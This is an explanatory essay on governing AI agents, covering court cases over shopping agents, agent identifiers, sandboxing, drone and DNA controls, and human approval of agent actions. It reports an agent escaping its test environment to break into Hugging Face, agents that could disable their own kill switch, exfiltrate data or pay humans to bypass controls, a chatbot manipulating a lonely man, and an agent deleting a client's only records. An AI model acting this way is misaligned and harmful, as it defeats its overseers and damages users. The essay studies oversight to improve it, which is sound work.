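Amazon again asked the appeals court to block Perplexity and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, so it did not end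 the case.

For now, a user's permission is probably enough under US hacking law if the agent works through the user's own computer, but it may not satisfy the website's terms. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who uses a forbidden agent could lose their account or even be sued.

Amazon has used those terms against Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) slightly overstates the case in treating the hacking law as no longer available to Amazon. Muse runs on computers in Meta's cloud, so its requests need not pass through the user's machine,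 and the appeals court said that this sort of difference might matter.

Calling an agent a "tool" could also hurt users in payment disputes. American law defines unauthorised use of a card as use by a person other than the customer. If an agent is only the customer's tool, a bank could argue that the customer made every payment the agent made, including the one for the €400 boots. The Ninth Circuit confined its reasoning to hacking laws, so another court could reject this argument, but card users can't be sure that it would.

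Whether websites should have a veto is a harder question. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, points out that site operators need some power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks. But they tend to claim too much power, and people could break the law by accident if they had to check the terms of every site they visit. Amazon's evidence of harm included the worry that the Assistant might not find users the best price or product, which the appeals court found weak. A sensible rule might let a site refuse agents that hide what they are or overload its servers, but make it harder to refuse an honest agent just because it doesn't look at advertisements.

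### Giving agents an identity

A rule like that depends on being able to recognise agents. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list by name which automated visitors may enter, but Manic found that Muse gave no name to list. Amazon's terms require agents to include a line of text identifying themselves in each request, but anyone can fake or omit that line.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) go further in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, arguing that agents need shared technical systems outside the agents themselves, much as online shopping needed a secure way to connect to websites. One part is an agent identifier, which can carry information about a particular agent, such as its developer and the tests it has passed. Another is identity binding, which links the agent to a person or company accountable for it. They also discuss ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

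An agent could sign each request to an online shop with a secret key, and the shop could check the signature against a public list. If the agent placed 500 fake orders, the shop could block it without blocking everyone who uses the same product. The shop could also ask the company that issued the agent's identifier to contact the person behind the agent. The shop wouldn't need to know the customer's name in advance. If it did, a permanent identifier would let every site track what a person's agent does.

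China has put this idea into official policy. In May 2026, three government bodies issued opinions (translated by Geopolitechs) that propose exploring registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. The opinions also call for research into compliant payments. Both proposals are plans and not yet duties.

The main weakness of identifiers is that developers have an incentive to keep their agents anonymous. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, honest developers lose customers to those whose agents pretend to be people. Identifiers are more likely to spread if they bring some benefit, such as access to a site or better protection in a payment dispute. Smaller steps, such as giving agents their own email addresses, may also help. Keverenge says Dots will soon get them, so a recipient could see that a message came from an agent.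 The reminder that the café received came from the firm's ordinary account, so nothing showed that an agent had sent it.

### Limiting where code runs

An agent doesn't need a shop's permission to run code, but the computer's owner can limit what it does. The owner can run the agent in a sandbox with copies of only the files it needs and let it connect only to approved sites, much as NVIDIA's NemoClaw does for OpenClaw.

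The protection a network limit gives depends on which sites it permits, because an agent can send data out through any permitted site that accepts uploads. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both controls still make accidents much less likely. The bookkeeping firm's agent could not have destroyed the client's only records if it had been working on a copy.

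Cloud-computing companies are the obvious candidates for a legal duty because they rent out the machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. The rule had not become final when President Biden left office a year later.

Identity checks would help an investigator trace an agent that attacked a hospital from a rented server. They would do less to stop the attack, because the cloud company can't usually tell what a customer's program is for, and criminals use stolen identities. A threshold based on large amounts of computing power would miss most agents, because the scaffold needs very little. If the model runs on another company's servers, a cheap rented machine or an old laptop can run the scaffold.

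### Machines, drones and DNA

Rules for physical devices have an advantage over most of the others, because many already apply no matter who or what gives the order. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to fit guards, emergency stops and safe control systems. A robot arm designed to stop when somebody opens its cage will do so whether a technician or a language model told it to move.

American rules for small commercial drones normally require a certified pilot, who must keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet. An agent can't hold the certificate, so a person remains responsible even if a model picks the route. Most drones must also broadcast an identity signal, but this only helps to find the operator afterwards. DJI, the largest drone maker, had a stronger limit in the software that stopped its drones from entering restricted American airspace, but in January 2025 it replaced this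 with a warning to pilots.

DNA synthesis may be the best case for controlling an actuator, because a dangerous order can often be recognised from the sequence itself, whereas a bank can tell almost nothing about a plan from the amount a customer spends. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare these orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

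The screening has gaps because not every company belongs to the group, a customer can split a sequence among several suppliers, and some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA. A 2024 US framework required screening only for buyers with federal research funding, and President Trump ordered a revision of it in May 2025. The case for closing these gaps is unusually strong because doing so would help against human criminals as much as against agents.

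### What gatekeepers can't see

An agent that uses a person's own login looks much like that person. A website can look for unnatural typing or mouse movements, but it will make mistakes, and people greatly outnumber agents on most sites. Suppose a shop has a million logins a day, of which 1% are agents that hide what they are. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of people:

```
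agents flagged:  10,000 × 90%  =  9,000
people flagged: 990,000 × 2%   = 19,800
```

More than two-thirds of the flagged visitors are people. Some will be disabled customers who use screen readers, voice control or other software that also produces unusual movements. Somebody who can't use a mouse may rely on an agent such as Muse to shop, so a site that bans all agents shuts that customer out more completely than anyone else.

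A general-purpose computer creates a different problem because it can substitute for most other actuators. An agent that can't order DNA or fly a drone can email somebody who can and offer to pay. The supplier deals with that person, who looks like an ordinary customer and may have a real laboratory. The payment might not involve a bank, since an agent needs only a secret key to hold cryptocurrency. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually have to identify their customers, and investigators can use that information later.

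Some harms don't require an AI model to have access to payments, accounts, code execution or machines. A chatbot can persuade a lonely man to cut off his family, or to hand over his savings himself, through conversation alone. His bank might question the transfer, but only the company running the model, if there is one, is in a position to stop the conversation.

Gates also slow automation that nobody objects to, such as a nightly backup or a monthly payment to a charity. It makes sense to base them on what could go wrong. A bank might let an agent renew a €9 subscription without an extra check, hold a €900 payment to a new seller for a day, and refuse to let an agent empty a savings account.

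## Human approval as the line between tool and agent

Many plans for keeping AI under control depend on a person approving actions before they happen, much as a bank that holds a €900 payment for a day will probably ask the customer to confirm it. If that person really decides, the model and its scaffold together look like a tool, but the system is in practice an agent when the person clicks "approve" without reading, like the planner whose user only presses Enter.

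### Three forms of control

On the night the disk fills up, the bookkeeping firm could require its agent to get approval before every action. At 2 a.m., the agent would then ask to delete a folder of client records and wait for an answer. The owner could instead approve a plan for making space before going home, or let the agent work while watching a list of its actions on a screen and press a button to stop it if necessary.

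Software that needs a person's approval for every action comes closest to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, though it still chooses what to propose.

A person who approves a plan can be making the decision themselves if the plan leaves nothing open. If the plan lists 212 files and ordinary software deletes exactly those, the owner of the files has decided what to delete. If it only says "free up disk space", the agent picks the files later, and the owner may have approved the loss of a client's records without knowing it. A signed payment mandate falls between these cases, because the agent chooses the shop but the bank can enforce the price limit.

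A system that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for human approval is an agent, even if someone is watching it. A stop button may let that person interrupt a long upload, but not recall a sent email. The agent also must not control the button. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) warns that an agent that can disable its own kill switch "is not contained".

### What China, the EU and Singapore ask for

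Three Chinese government bodies came close to drawing a legal line based on approval in the opinions on agents they issued in May 2026. Item 6, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know and "the ultimate decision-making authority" even for decisions the agent makes alone.

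The text doesn't assign any decision to a group, so buying the hiking boots could fall into any of them. It also doesn't explain how a user can have ultimate authority over an email the agent has already sent.

The document is high-level policy, with no numbered risk tiers and no date on which duties begin. Item 11 does call for "tiered governance", in which regulators would decide what agents may do in sensitive sectors and could require filings, tests and recalls. Oversight of office and entertainment agents would rely mostly on companies' self-assessments and platform rules. The government also wants more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, which would be hard to achieve if people had to approve every action.

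Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems, such as the hiring agent, so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

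None of this requires a person to approve each action. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so for some systems it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to stop it.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. A second reviewer helps, but perhaps less than expected. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of errors, together they catch 51%, but they catch fewer if both trust the same misleading score.

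Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing, and treats all four as ways to run an agent. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits.

As in its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA prefers that the system enforce approval steps rather than rely on instructions in the prompt, which a model may not follow. The framework recommends refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it is unreachable. Under that default, the bookkeeping firm's records would still have existed in the morning.

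The framework describes how Tencent applies these ideas to CodeBuddy, its coding agent. CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. If a command looks suspicious, the user must approve it again, even after allowing similar ones.

### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law has long had to deal with people who approve whatever a computer recommends. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions about people only when those decisions are based "solely on automated processing". It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign off on each result.

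The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for that information, it told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, such as the lender, made the actual decisions.

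The court had to decide whether a score could be a "decision". Nobody disputed that software produced the score or that refusing a loan was serious enough (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court ruled that a score is a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

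The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

If a recruiter at the hotel chain confirmed the hiring agent's 780 rejections in an hour, or one every 4.6 seconds, a court could reasonably find that the agent had made the decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA was a separate company and the hotel chain runs the agent itself. An applicant might instead argue that the recruiter's clicks added nothing, so the rejections were still "solely" automated. Either way, the court would have to look at how people used the system, not just at whether it had an approval button.

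Article 22 covers only decisions about people. The client whose records the bookkeeping agent deleted would need a different law.

### When a reviewer can check the reasons

Since 2016, US federal law has drawn a different line by exempting some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

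The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the guidance keeps the existing legal framework. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one of the main changes is that it more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. A doctor who sees only one option has to accept or reject it, much like someone answering an agent's permission request, so it matters even more that the doctor can check the reasons for the recommendation.

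For example, a program might recommend a lower dose and show the patient's kidney test and the dosing rule it applied. A doctor can check that in a minute. If the program shows only "lower the dose", the doctor has to either trust it or work out the dose themselves.

An agent's request could meet a similar standard. The bookkeeper would learn almost nothing from "Run `cleanup.sh`?" but would learn what matters from "Delete 312 client files with no backup?" CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. But a model's explanation can be wrong, so it would be safer for ordinary software to count the files and check for a backup.

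The FDA test depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a program could qualify for the exemption even if some doctors never look at the reasons it gives. The SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, depends on what the lender actually does. A rule for agents would need to cover both what people are able to check and whether they check it, because they cannot check a request if its consequences are hidden, and they often won't even when the consequences are explained.

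The medical exemption also relies on a trained professional, but IMDA points out that people who use agents to write software may not have the expertise to review the result.

### Do people read what they approve?

The largest set of figures is from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since careful users would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Many of the plan rejections probably concern how to write the program rather than its safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a plan than to a request to run a command that comes after dozens of others.

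Many users also avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

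Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers were probably less careful than people whose own code or database was at risk. A system can also achieve a high catch rate by blocking too much, although one customer, Gusto, found that only about 10% of its sessions included a block. Even so, the 13.6% figure would have to be very wrong for the oversight it measures to be effective.

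In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that the use of automatic approval already rose with experience, from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users had partly replaced approving actions with watching the agent work, which may be a sensible use of their attention.

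Controlled studies in medicine also find automation bias, even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

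### Approving everything or only what can't be undone

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, of which 40 are irreversible. We assume that 1 in 200 actions is harmful, or two a day, and that this rate is the same for reversible and irreversible actions. We also assume that a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests, then tires and catches 30%.

If the reviewer has to approve everything:

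```
fresh:   50 actions × 1/200 × 90% = 0.225 caught
tired:  350 actions × 1/200 × 30% = 0.525 caught
total:  0.75 of 2 harmful actions a day, or 37.5%
```

If the agent asks only about the 40 irreversible actions, the reviewer stays fresh and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them. The other 360 actions go ahead without review. Over a year of 250 working days:

| | Approve all 400 | Approve only the 40 irreversible |
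|---|---|---|
| Harmful irreversible actions carried out | 31 | 5 |
| Harmful reversible actions carried out | 281 | 450 |
| Reviewing time per day, at 30 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions lets through more harmful actions in total, but far fewer irreversible ones. It is the better choice if an irreversible mistake does at least 6.4 times as much damage as a reversible one. For the bookkeeping firm, restoring a misplaced file might take ten minutes, while rebuilding a client's records costs $100,000.

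The scaffold has to identify which actions are irreversible, and it will sometimes be wrong. A command that looks like an ordinary edit might overwrite the only copy of a file. But in this example, requiring approval only for actions the scaffold flags as irreversible prevents more harmful irreversible actions than requiring approval for every action, unless the scaffold misses at least 58% of them.

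The assumption about fresh reviewers matters more. If reviewers stopped harmful actions at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% early and 5% later, about 42 of the year's 50 harmful irreversible actions would go through under the selective policy, compared with 47 if every action needed approval. Asking less often is of little use if people don't read the first few requests either. But it does free up enough time that a reviewer could spend two minutes on each of the 40 requests and still finish in less than half the time needed to approve every action.

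It therefore makes sense for software to check every action and for a person to review the few that matter most. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But a system that takes 360 actions a day without asking anyone is an agent, so a law that regulated "tools" that ask before every action more lightly would reward companies for choosing the less safe design.

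### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a junior employee approve all 400 actions, and the employee misses the deletion. The firm can blame the employee, and the agent's vendor can point out that its customer approved the command. Yet the employee did not choose how many requests appeared, how they were worded or what the default settings were.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift responsibility from the officials who adopted it and the company that built it to the person operating it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification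 and evidence to public review before using the algorithm.

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight works only if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough understanding of what it is doing, enough self-control and the right intentions. The junior employee has the power to reject one command but lacks most of what is needed to judge it. A senior bookkeeper who receives 40 clearly explained requests and has the authority to switch off the agent is in a much better position.

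Keeping people involved also has value beyond the number of errors they catch. A rejected job applicant may want to explain a gap in their work history to somebody who can change the result. Where Article 22 allows an automated decision because of a contract or the applicant's consent, it still guarantees the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The reviewer then looks at one case that somebody has already questioned, which is much easier than spotting two bad actions among 400.

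Green's criticism is convincing where an organisation uses approval as its main protection and has never tested it, but weaker where approval is limited to a few serious actions and backed by other controls. The law could therefore require whoever sets the reviewer's workload to prove that the review works. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject actions and how quickly they respond, but a low rejection rate doesn't prove that review is failing, because the agent may rarely make mistakes.

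A better test would copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert a harmless request that looks dangerous. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. If the bookkeeping firm's reviewers missed most of the planted requests, the firm would have little reason to blame the employee who missed the truly dangerous one.
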